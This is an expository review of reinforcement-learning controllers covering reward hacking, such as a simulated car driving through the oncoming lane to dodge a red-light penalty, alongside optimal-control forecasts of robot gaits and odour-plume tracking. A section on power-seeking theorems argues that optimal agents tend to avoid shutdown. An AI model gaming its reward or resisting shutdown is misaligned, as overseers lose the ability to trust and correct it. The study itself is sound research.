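In the standard simulated walking task for humanoids, a run ends when the torso drops below a set height. This rule saves computing time and keeps prolonged thrashing on the floor from obscuring the credit for the good steps before it. Batra and his team removed the rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible, according to their account in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. They classified gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and they assumed that no gait could score zero for both feet. The humanoid fell over and learned to move along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

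Dharna and colleagues count this among the cases in which a controller exploited bugs in a physics engine, but they do not identify a particular bug, and the researchers had asked for unusual gaits. Without the height rule, nothing required the robot to stay upright. The search method probably mattered too, since it was designed to look for new behaviour and so was more likely to find a gait like this one.

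The other case happened on real equipment, a tokamak in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils hold a hot plasma away from the walls. Martin Riedmiller of Google DeepMind told the podcast TalkRL about training a controller for it. The controller produced 19 outputs for the coils 10,000 times a second, and the reward depended on how closely the plasma's boundary matched a target shape.

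The first controller that worked kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the plant's physicists had not thought possible. It did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again because they feared something would eventually break. The team had not known about this limit, so they had not included it in training. Once they added it, the controller learned a different strategy.

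This account rests only on Riedmiller's recollection in an interview, and he does not say which coils were strained or by how much. I still find it the most worrying of these cases. The controller did exactly what the team wanted with the plasma, so better results on the plasma would not have revealed the problem. Even a perfect simulation of the plasma could have missed it, because the strain was on the machine. Riedmiller is more upbeat, saying the strategy also gave the physicists a new insight.

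### Which traffic rules emerge?

The driving study by Sisask and colleagues is useful because it examines wanted and unwanted behaviour in the same controllers. The team, from the University of Tartu in Estonia, hopes to run a learned controller on a real car in the city. They trained the controllers on a map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes, without recordings of human driving. Each training run put 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, into a 200-metre square. Copies of one controller drove them among parked cars and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

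A vehicle earns 0.25 points for each waypoint on its route. It loses points for collisions, hitting the road edge, crossing a red light's stop line and accelerating harshly. The reward also includes small terms for keeping to the centre of the lane, pointing along it and keeping moving. Most of the weights vary at random between vehicles, so the traffic includes both careful and reckless drivers. The reward has no terms for stop signs, right of way or giving way to pedestrians.

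Turning from the correct lane was one rule that emerged almost completely. In 128 test scenes, the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, and it changed lanes in time in all but one. It usually changed lanes early for right turns but waited until one to three seconds before left turns.

Cars also learned to avoid each other at junctions without following the legal rules of priority. In 63 scenes, two cars were on course to collide where a side road met a main road or roundabout. None collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the controller changed the outcome in only one scene. The reward doesn't favor the legal convention, because any shared convention about who goes first prevents crashes equally well.

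Behaviour at pedestrian crossings was similar. When a pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove in front in 15%. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, it stopped in 39%. Driving behind a pedestrian avoids a collision and adds little delay, whereas stopping for one who is still waiting makes the car reach its next waypoint later and earns no reward.

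The team then tested the controllers in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. The team had deliberately left out a penalty for not stopping, because their map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs. Without that penalty, stopping at an empty junction could only lower the controller's reward. I would not call this reward hacking, since the controller was not getting around a penalty.

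The penalty for running red lights led to reward hacking. The simulator represents a light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points if it touches the line while the light is red. In about 16% of the 110 violations the team examined, the car pulled into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line.

In the other 84% of violations, the light changed after the car had crossed the line but before it was fully inside the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training simulator did not. The raw count therefore overstates reward hacking by a factor of about six.

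The team compared its two networks, called Deep Sets and Transformer after their designs, with Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system whose network is about ten times larger:

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV, driving score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6, driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, Gigaflow's combined score | 93.6% | 96.4% | 99.2% |

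The first three tests run in CARLA, where the driving score combines distance completed with penalties for violations. Waymax replays situations from real traffic. Traffic violations explain only part of the gap. The cars also left their route in 45% of CARLA runs and got stuck in 17%, and unlike Gigaflow, they had not trained on CARLA's maps. The Transformer and Gigaflow had broadly similar rates of collision with vehicles and pedestrians.

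Gigaflow ran very few red lights, even though, as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, it used almost the same lights and penalties. The loophole in the reward therefore did not by itself determine whether a controller would use it. Differences in maps, network size or training might explain this, but the study does not separate their effects.

To close the loophole, Sisask and colleagues propose a further penalty for driving through the junction on a red light. They also suggest penalising cars that pass a waiting pedestrian. They have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way, so for that they suggest adding examples of human driving.

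### Could anyone have foreseen these exploits?

Designers can find some flaws in a reward function before training by calculating the returns it gives. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks. One is to describe two trajectories that any sensible person would rank the same way and calculate which has the higher return. The paper compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of nine published driving rewards, seven gave the crash the higher return.

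Another check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. It finds the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the undiscounted return. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. By this measure, even the strictest would approve of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, so road-safety standards don't really apply to it.)

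The same approach would have exposed the red-light loophole, because adding up the penalties along a path through the oncoming lane would have shown none for the red light. For CoastRunners, the comparison requires the reward, the time targets take to reappear, the length of a run and the discount factor. Outsiders often lack these numbers. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one thoroughly described the reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

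Jia and Xu could have tested for the jet shortcut by fixing the jets at full power for one simulated run and calculating the return. I think holding each actuator at its limits is a good routine test for any controller, because it takes little compute to simulate and needs no theory about what training will find.

The other cases are harder. People could have expected the Doom controller to exploit some error in its model, but finding the particular error takes a search much like training. The people who wrote the tokamak controller's reward did not know about the tokamak's limit, but they could have learned of it by asking the physicists, to whom it was obvious. In the humanoid case, the researchers considered a gait without foot contact but wrongly ruled it out.

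*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that checking by hand for unwanted incentives is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. That seems right if the aim is to find every loophole, because somebody has to think of a trajectory before comparing it with another. There is also a theoretical reason to expect loopholes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of rewards unhackable if raising the return under one can never lower it under the other. Across all controllers, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank controllers differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This result implies that some bad controllers exist, though training will not necessarily reach them.

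We also know little about how often inspection would have helped, because designers probably remove most loopholes before publication. Eight teams that had published driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the controller behaved well. Such adjustment catches blatant exploits, but only those that appear during the designer's own tests.

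### Are these failures of learning?

A common answer is that the algorithm worked correctly and the designer made the mistake. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead. They attribute this to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the algorithm. Knox and colleagues object even to the term "reward hacking" because they think it unfairly blames the agent.

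I mostly agree about the blame, so better algorithms won't solve the problem and may well make it worse. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a stronger learner can find loopholes that a weaker one misses. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by varying network size, action precision and observation noise in four environments with flawed rewards. More capable agents typically earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

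The reply also uses a very broad definition of "specification". Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment and every assumption behind it, even details that never occurred to the designer. By that definition, the tokamak team misspecified the task because they didn't know a detail of someone else's machine. That is accurate, but it doesn't help the team find the next specification error.

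The reply also doesn't cover every case, since a controller can learn a goal that matches a correct reward during training but diverges from it afterward. Even the jet shortcut can't be explained by specification alone. Jia and Xu's first two controllers at the highest Reynolds number had the same reward and the same simulator, but only the second ran its jets at their limits. If the shortcut earned the higher return, the first controller avoided it only because training had failed to find it, and if it earned the lower return, the second controller had failed to learn the better strategy.

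## Can a strategy be predicted from the reward and the physics before training?

It is hard to tell whether training has found the best strategy for a reward without knowing what that strategy is. Control theorists could work this out for simple machines long before reinforcement learning, and their results can serve as forecasts. A designer derives the optimal behaviour from the reward and the equations of motion, then expects a trained controller to do something similar. The forecast will be right if the equations are accurate and training gets close to the optimum. Much of the evidence on both conditions comes from walking robots, and training falls short of the optimum surprisingly often.

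### Full force one way, then the other

Suppose a machine's state $s$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)\,a, \qquad |a| \le 1$$

where $a$ is the action. The action's effect is proportional to its size, as it is for a torque applied to a rigid body. The designer wants to maximise the total of $r(s) - c(a)$ over the run, where $c$ is a charge for acting. According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from the 1950s, the best action at every moment is the one that maximises

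$$H = r(s) - c(a) + p^{\top}\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big)$$

Here $p$, the costate, measures how much the rest of the run would improve if the state shifted slightly.

If the reward does not penalize actions, $a$ appears only in the term $p^{\top}g(s)\,a$. This term is linear in $a$, so it is largest at one end of the action's range. The best action is therefore +1 when $p^{\top}g(s)$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, which engineers call bang-bang control. If $p^{\top}g(s)$ stays at exactly zero for a while, this argument does not determine the best action.

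A standard example is the double integrator, a cart on a frictionless track. It must travel a distance of 1 and stop there as soon as possible, with an acceleration of at most 1. The costate that multiplies the acceleration changes at a constant rate, so it passes through zero at most once, and the cart switches from full acceleration to full braking only once. It accelerates for a time $T$, covering a distance of $T^2/2$, and then brakes for the same time and distance. The total distance is $T^2 = 1$, so the cart accelerates for 1 time unit and brakes for 1.

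Penalizing acceleration changes the form of the solution. If full acceleration is penalized as much per unit of time as delay, the cart should accelerate for 0.58 time units, coast for 1.15 and brake for 0.58. If the penalty is proportional to $a^2$, the best acceleration varies smoothly. For a trip of 2.45 time units, the cart should lower its acceleration steadily from +1 to −1, which gives a total penalty of 0.82, compared with 2 for the fastest trip.

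A designer can therefore predict something about a strategy from how the reward penalizes actions alone. The rewards for the vibrating cylinders and for the jets held at their limits did not penalize actions. The acrobot's reward makes its task a minimum-time problem, and the evolved rule list always applies full torque, although zero torque was also available.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, tested how far this carries over to learned controllers. A standard controller draws each torque from a bell curve, so it can choose any value in the range. They replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin flip between the two extremes of that range. Across four learning algorithms and various simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking dog, the restricted controllers generally did as well as the standard ones.

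The standard controllers also drifted towards the extremes on their own on several tasks. When swinging up a pole on a cart, with large actions penalized, the standard controller used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to balance it.

The restricted controllers might have scored well only because big random pushes explore more of the environment. To check this, Seyde and colleagues trained new controllers to copy standard ones that had already been trained, which largely removes the need to explore. Copies limited to full force did about as well as unrestricted copies on every task except the walking humanoid. The humanoid task's reward includes a penalty for large actions, so this exception is roughly what the theory predicts.

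The maximum principle gives the form of the action much more easily than its timing, which is most of the strategy in a legged robot. For the cylinders, it predicts that the motors switch between full power in each direction. The switching times depend on the costate, and finding the costate would require also solving the equations for the water.

### Gaits that save energy

A gait is the order and timing in which the feet touch the ground. In 1981, Hoyt and Taylor proposed that horses change gait as they speed up because each gait is cheapest over a certain range of speeds. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether the same principle would produce gaits in a 12-kilogram, four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Their reward was

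$$r = -20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\tau^{\top}\dot{q} + 20\,v^*$$

where $v^*$ is the target speed, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, and $\omega$ is the turning rate. The fourth term charges for energy, as the torques $\tau$ of the 12 motors times their joint speeds $\dot{q}$. The last is a survival bonus. A robot that stands still scores zero, because its speed penalty cancels the bonus. The reward contains nothing about feet.

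Each of the three target speeds had its own controller. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, landing one foot at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, landing its feet in diagonal pairs. At 1.5 it bounced on all four feet at once (pronking) and spent about half of each cycle in the air. The real robot used the same footfall patterns.

The study compared these controllers in simulation with model-predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a simplified model of the robot. People had fixed its footfall pattern by hand. The energy figures are per metre travelled, presumably in joules:

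| Gait | Target speed (m/s) | Learned controller | Model-predictive control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walk | 0.375 | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| Trot | 0.9 | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| Bounce | 1.5 | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The learned controllers used 65%, 47% and 3% less energy than the baseline. These savings are little evidence of whether each gait suits its speed, because both methods used the same gait in each comparison and the baseline does not try to save energy when it swings a leg. A better test is to run the baseline with each of the three gaits over a range of speeds. When Fu and colleagues did this, walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at medium speeds and bouncing at high speeds. Someone could have plotted energy use against speed for each gait before any training and correctly predicted all three gaits.

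Biologists compare the gaits of animals of different sizes with the Froude number,

$$F = \frac{v^2}{g\,h}$$

where $v$ is speed, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $h$ is the height of the hip. An animal that walks on stiff legs moves its body over each foot in an arc of radius $h$, which requires a downward acceleration of $v^2/h$. Gravity can supply at most $g$, so above $F = 1$ a stiff-legged walker leaves the ground.

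The published figures imply a hip height of about 0.27 metres, so $gh$ is about 2.65. The real robot's measured speeds were 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 metres per second. Squaring these and dividing by 2.65 gives Froude numbers of 0.059, 0.32 and 1.11. Fu and colleagues compare them with values for animals at the boundaries between gaits:

| Gait | Robot | Sheep | Horses | Dogs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
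| Walk | 0.059 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Trot | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Bounce (canter or gallop in animals) | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 1.73 |

The match with sheep is weaker than it looks because the animal values are for speeds at which animals change gait, while the robot's are for speeds that the researchers chose. The robot also ran 14% faster than its highest target of 1.5 metres per second, at which its Froude number would have been 0.85.

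If we use the animal values as a forecast instead, the sheep's value of 1.10 corresponds to 1.7 metres per second on this robot, and those for horses and dogs correspond to about 2.1. The Froude number therefore gives the right order of gaits and a rough idea of the speeds. Training at many target speeds to find where the robot's gait changes would be a much better test.

Without the energy penalty, the robot tapped its feet rapidly at every speed. The result also depended on the ground. With the penalty, all ten training runs on perfectly flat ground ended in tilted, unstable gaits, and the natural gaits appeared only when the simulated ground was slightly uneven. The energy argument is simplest on perfectly flat ground, but a designer who relied on it there would have predicted the wrong gaits.

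### When training misses the optimum

Fu and colleagues next tried to train one controller for all speeds by picking target speeds at random. It learned only to walk and trot, and at high speed it trotted, which wastes energy. The robot and the reward formula had not changed, but training did not find the better high-speed strategy that the bouncing controller had already learned.

The size of the energy penalty suggests why. If the figures above are in joules, the penalty takes about 0.4 points per step from a possible 7.5 during the walk, and about 5 from a possible 30 during the bounce. A robot can earn most of the reward by keeping to its target speed with any gait. To change from a trot to a bounce, it would probably have to go through clumsy mixtures of the two and lose more reward by stumbling than it gained by saving energy.

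The team avoided this problem by using the three single-speed controllers as teachers. The new controller copied them at first and then relied increasingly on the reward. It learned all three gaits and changed smoothly between them.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, attribute the problem to the form of the reward. Energy use per second grows with speed, so a penalty weight that suits a slow walk may be far too large or too small for a run. They instead penalized energy use per distance and limited the energy term to between 0 and 1. With this reward, a single controller for a similar robot, the Unitree Go1, learned several gaits without teachers. It landed its feet one at a time up to about 0.4 metres per second, and in diagonal pairs at higher speeds. Above 1.7 metres per second,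 it trotted with all four feet briefly off the ground.

The weight on the energy term still mattered. Without the term, the robot bounced at every speed. When the researchers raised the weight from 1 to 1.5, the robot stood still whenever the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 metres per second.

Bouncing is thus the energy-saving gait at high speed in one study and the wasteful default in the other. This may be partly because the two formulas count energy differently. When a motor brakes a joint, torque times speed is negative, so the formula in Fu and colleagues subtracts some energy from the total. The formula in Liang and colleagues uses absolute values and adds the braking energy instead, because the motors do not recharge the battery. A bouncing robot brakes hard on every landing, so its calculated energy use is much lower under the first formula. The robots and training methods also differed,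 and nobody has separated these causes.

Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, came closer to predicting a strategy in advance. Earlier work had found that trotting was the efficient gait at 0.6 to 1.6 metres per second, so they checked whether their energy penalty was working by seeing if the robot learned to trot. Without the penalty, it learned to bound, landing its front feet together and then its hind feet. Adding the penalty produced a trot and reduced the cost of transport (energy divided by weight and distance) from 1.18 to 0.28 on average over 12 training runs. The trotting robots did slightly worse on rough ground.

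Kordos and colleagues also removed the limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities while keeping the energy penalty. The cost of transport rose to 1.53, and the robot exceeded at least one of those limits in 53% of steps. They say the robot exploited the simulator.

It doesn't seem to have exploited it very well. Compared with the trotting robot, this one was less accurate at following commands and managed less difficult terrain, and it used more than five times as much energy. Removing a limit cannot lower the best reward available, since the robot could still trot. The controller therefore probably settled on a strategy that was poor even by its own reward. (The energy comparison comes from flat ground, so it doesn't quite prove this for the training terrain.)

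Seyde and colleagues produced a similar failure by combining rare rewards with a penalty for large actions. Standard controllers learned to do nothing and scored zero. Controllers limited to full force could not avoid the penalty, so they kept moving, found the reward and solved the tasks. In this extreme case, the full-force controllers did better even though they, unlike the standard ones, could not represent the best strategy.

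### Staying upright

*DeepTransition* (Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2023) proposes that the main reason for changing gait is viability rather than energy. A state is viable if the robot can still avoid falling from there.

A simulated A1 robot learned to cross a row of eight gaps, each 14 to 20 centimetres wide, with 14 centimetres of solid ground between them. The robot trotted up to the gaps and pronked across them, although nobody had specified either gait. A real A1 later crossed four gaps of up to 30 centimetres in the same way. It received the gap positions from a matching simulation instead of sensing them.

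After the simulated robot switched to pronking, the variation in its stride duration fell from 0.38 to 0.31 (standard deviation divided by mean) and the variation in stride length from 0.44 to 0.35. Its cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93, and its feet hit the ground harder. Shafiee and colleagues conclude that neither energy nor impact force explains the change of gait, leaving viability as the remaining explanation.

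This comparison is a slightly unfair test of the energy account because it sets a trot on solid ground against a pronk over gaps. A fairer test would compare the energy that different gaits use over the same gaps. However, controllers forced to use a single gait throughout succeeded only 48% of the time when walking, 25% when bounding and 13% when trotting, while the best controllers that were free to choose their gait nearly always got across. Comparing the energy use of these gaits means little if most of them usually fail to cross.

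The two accounts are compatible if the need to avoid falling limits which gaits are possible and energy use helps determine which of those the robot adopts. On flat ground a robot can stay up with almost any gait, so energy use has more influence. The flat-ground data in the same study cannot distinguish between the accounts, because changing from a walk to a trot at the right speed both reduced the robot's energy use and made it steadier.

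Viability is also hard to use for prediction. It rules out trotting across wide gaps, but an engineer would still have to test whether pronking works better than bounding. Computing the full set of viable states is also generally impractical for a machine with this many joints.

The team also trained 27 controllers with low, medium or high weights on progress without falling, on energy and on impact force. The most successful controller had a high weight on progress and low weights on the other two, and it crossed every gap. Fourteen of the 27 never moved, and all of these had either a low weight on progress or a high weight on energy. This is easy to predict, since a robot that stands still uses little energy and does not fall into a gap.

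In some of the classic evidence for the energy account, Hoyt and Taylor briefly trained horses to walk and trot at speeds where they would normally use another gait, and the horses' energy use rose steeply at those speeds. Shafiee and colleagues imitated this by training a robot at one speed and then changing its stride length by hand, and they found a similarly steep rise. The rise was much shallower when they trained the robot over the whole range of speeds.

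They suggest that the steep curves partly reflect a lack of practice, because the horses had spent years refining each gait at its normal speeds and only a short time at other speeds. Only the shapes of the curves match, but this matters for prediction. Measuring the energy a gait uses at a speed where the controller never trained will exaggerate the benefit of switching gaits.

### Which gait is cheapest?

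Four-legged robots usually learn to trot when researchers train them without specifying a gait, but other gaits used less energy in *AllGaits* (Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert, 2024). The study trained one controller for the Go1 robot to use nine gaits, and enforced the timing of each with a network of coupled oscillators. It measured energy use, as cost of transport, at 28 speeds with 100 combinations of body height, foot clearance and foot position. Walking used the least energy up to 0.9 metres per second. From there up to 3 metres per second, pacing, in which the legs on the same side move together, used the least.

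The ranking of gaits by energy use depended on posture. At low speeds, trotting used the least energy when the feet swung around a point directly below the hips, but not when the feet could sit further back, closer to the robot's centre of mass. A forecast that fixed the foot position at a plausible value would have given the wrong gait.

Bellegarda and colleagues think trotting is common because most rewards penalise body rotation, jerky joint motion or large forces as well as energy use. At low speeds, trotting keeps the body steadiest and uses only slightly more energy than walking. If they are right, the usual gait can be predicted from the complete reward, but not from the energy term alone.

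Later studies found different gaits to be the most efficient. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured four gaits and found that trotting had the lowest cost of transport at 0.5 and 1 metre per second, and pronking at 1.5 and 2. This fits the bouncing A1 but not the pacing Go1. The differences were small. At the highest speed, the cost of transport was 1.08 for pronking and 1.16 for trotting. In *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots* (2025), walking used 59% of the energy of trotting over the speeds tested. That study estimated energy from joint accelerations and torques, and most of the total came from legs in the air. A walking robot lifts one leg at a time and a trotting robot lifts two, so this method almost guarantees a lower estimate for walking.

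Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, testing 11 gaits on seven kinds of terrain at five levels of difficulty and four speeds. Trotting had the lowest cost of transport in about 25% of the combinations, but it kept the body steadiest in more than half. Bounding and galloping were best over wide gaps.

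Each of the 11 gaits ranked first on energy, steadiness or joint smoothness in at least one combination of terrain, difficulty and speed. This result is less striking because there were 140 combinations for each measure, which gave the gaits 420 chances to rank first.

Bellegarda and Ijspeert also trained a controller with the same reward but no enforced gait. In most cases it was not the best, which they take as a sign that free training can get stuck in local optima, strategies that no small change can improve. The evidence is weaker here than in the mixed-speed experiment, because the free controller had the smoothest joints in most cases, so its strategy may be a reasonable trade-off between the terms of its reward. Comparing the total reward of each controller would show which explanation is right.

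A gait's duty factor, the fraction of each cycle that a foot spends on the ground, may be a better thing to predict than its name. *Duty Factor Predicts Robust Constrained Quadrupedal Locomotion Across Gait Types* (2026) compares walking and trotting and finds that performance depends much more on duty factor than on which of the two gaits is used. A walk and a trot with the same duty factor can perform about equally well. The physics may therefore determine the duty factor quite closely while the order in which the feet move is almost random, although the study covers only these two gaits.

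### Predictions that don't need the reward

All of these forecasts start from a known reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines optimal behaviour when the reward is unknown. It concludes that, in many environments, most rewards make it optimal to keep options open.

They define the power of a state $s$ as the average return that an optimal controller could get from there, over a range of possible rewards $R$:

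$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the best achievable return under $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the controller can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

A robot can either switch itself off for good or continue to a hallway, from which it can reach any of three docks and stay there. The four final states, off and the three docks, each give some reward per step. If these rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of the hallway is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the final states in 24 ways. For a robot that cares only about its long-run average reward, switching off is best in 6 of them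 and continuing is best in 18.

The main theorem generalises this counting argument. It applies to controllers that maximise average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1, and compares two sets of long-run behaviours available from the same state. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger, and that neither set shares states with the other behaviours that could be optimal. Then, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. An optimal controller therefore tends not to end up in any one particular resting state, including being shut down.

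"Most rewards" here means most rearrangements of a reward among the states, with each counted once. Designers do not choose rewards that way. The acrobot's reward, for example, makes it best to end the run as soon as possible. The theorem allows such exceptions, but this one shows why the theorem adds little when the reward is known. The walking robot's reward, by contrast, includes a survival bonus designed to make staying up worthwhile.

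The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a controller that can observe the whole state. Robots have continuous joint angles and imperfect sensors. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to extend to such cases but have not proved it.

The most important assumption here is that the controller is optimal. The proof compares the best possible behaviours, whereas training can compare only behaviours that the controller has tried. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a fork where an enormous number of actions are available. One branch leads to two final states, and half of the actions lead to each. The other leads to three, but two of them can each be reached by only a single action. An optimal controller has more options on the second branch. A controller that learns by trying random actions would in practice never find those two states, so it has more options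 on the first.

Even for optimal controllers, the action that maximises reward can differ from the one that leads to more power. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two thirds of rewards, so choosing the state with more power would usually be suboptimal.

A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the reward, can redirect it from one outcome to another in the larger set. For most parameter settings, such a procedure also picks an outcome in the larger set, even if its choices are far from optimal. The paper's counterexample is a procedure that picks the same outcome for all parameter settings.

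This is a more promising basis for predictions about trained controllers, because researchers can test it by changing the reward and training again. The gait experiments suggest that the results will vary. Adding an energy penalty made a bounding robot trot, but the A1 robot trained on all speeds at once kept trotting even at speeds where its reward favoured bouncing.

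## How is a strategy identified from a controller's behaviour?

Training can miss the strategy that its reward favours, so researchers have to look at what a controller does. For a walking robot this can be easy, because a plot of when each foot touches the ground is usually enough to name the gait. Most behaviour has no established names. Researchers have to decide from recorded trajectories where one kind of behaviour ends and the next begins, what the controller is responding to, and whether another explanation would fit the same recordings.

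### Tracking an odour plume

In one of the most thorough attempts to identify a controller's strategy, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated insect that learned to find the source of a smell (*Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*). They built it partly because nobody can yet record much brain activity from a small insect in free flight.

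In the simulator, the source releases puffs of odour at random into a wind of 0.5 metres per second. The puffs drift downwind, spread out and wander sideways, so the insect meets the odour only in patches. Twenty-five times a second, the controller receives the odour concentration at its position and the two components of the wind velocity relative to its body. It outputs a turn and a forward speed of up to 2.5 metres per second. A run lasts at most 12 seconds.

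The network is recurrent, meaning its internal state carries information from one time step to the next. This state has 64 units and feeds two smaller networks, one that chooses the action and one that estimates the return during training.

The preprint *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) specifies the reward. The controller receives 100 points for coming within 20 centimetres of the source and loses 10 for straying more than two metres from the plume. It also receives a small penalty for each step and a small reward for each bit of progress towards the source. The reward does not specify how to search when the odour disappears.

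The team trained 14 networks with PPO, each from different random weights. Training began with a million steps in constant wind, followed by four million in wind that changed direction about every three seconds. They then tested every network in four settings: constant wind, a single 45-degree switch in wind direction, repeated switches, and a sparse plume with 40% of the usual puffs. Each network made 240 runs per setting, one for each combination of 15 starting positions, eight headings and two starting times. The team analysed in detail only the five networks with the most successful runs.

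Singh and colleagues divided the behaviour of these five into three modules:

| Module | Time since last odour | Typical movement |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Under 0.5 seconds | Straight towards the source inside the plume, or weaving in and out along its edge |
| Recovering | About 0.5 seconds | Large, irregular moves, usually across the wind |
| Lost | Usually over 1 second | Spiralling or slithering, often with a slow drift |

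Moths and flies behave similarly, surging upwind when they smell the odour and casting from side to side when they lose it. However, their casts gradually widen, while controllers that lose the odour mostly go round in circles or oscillate.

The researchers chose the threshold for "lost" by eye for each network, and it ranges from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. They defined the modules by time since the last odour, so sorting the recordings this way can't by itself show that the controller tracks that time.

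A separate test gives better evidence. The team trained a classifier to predict the controller's next action from six coarse options, such as a fast left turn. Using only the current sensor readings, the classifier was right 49% to 74% of the time, depending on the network. The team then added four quantities missing from those readings: the insect's heading, the time since it last encountered the odour, and running averages of odour concentration and of odour encounters. Accuracy rose to 67–84%, and the time since the last odour encounter was always one of the two most useful inputs.

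### Does it follow the plume or the wind?

In constant wind, the plume stretches straight downwind from the source. A controller that flies upwind therefore takes the same path as one that follows the plume, and recordings in constant wind could not distinguish them, however many were made. When the wind changes direction, the existing puffs drift the new way, but the line they form still points the old way, so the two controllers would fly in different directions.

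Singh and colleagues compared each controller's direction of travel with the current wind and with the plume's centreline, which they found by simulating puffs that never wander sideways. After the wind switched direction once, by 45 degrees, all five networks typically flew at about 45 degrees to the upwind direction and almost exactly along the centreline. A controller that was well inside the plume when the wind switched kept the same actions until it reached the edge, even though its wind reading had changed.

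This is strong evidence against the simplest rule, flying upwind whenever there is odour, but weaker evidence that the network works out where the centreline is. The measurements come only from the tracking module of successful runs, so if a controller had turned upwind after the switch and left the plume, its later steps would have dropped out of the sample. A controller that just turned back whenever it crossed the plume's edge would also follow the centreline on average. Giving the network a false wind reading without moving the plume would help to distinguish these possibilities.

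Singh and colleagues predict that real insects will also follow the centreline more visibly when the wind shifts. Biologists can test this prediction because the strategy is described precisely.

### Memory and the recurrent state

To find out how much memory the task needs, the team also trained networks without recurrence, which received the last 2 to 12 sets of readings as input. A longer history helped most in the difficult settings, where the wind switched or the odour was sparse. The recurrent networks did better than all the non-recurrent ones in every setting.

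The comparison with the recurrent networks is not quite equal, because they had an easier first stage and trained for five million steps, while the non-recurrent networks trained for two million steps without that stage. The easier stage did not help the non-recurrent networks when the researchers tried it, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The effect of a longer history is clearer, because the non-recurrent networks all trained in the same way.

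Most traces of past input in the recurrent networks fade within about 12 steps, or half a second. Each network also has at least one much slower trace, with a time constant of 57 to 117 steps. Singh and colleagues conclude that short memory and reflexes may be enough in steady wind, but that shifting wind requires longer memory.

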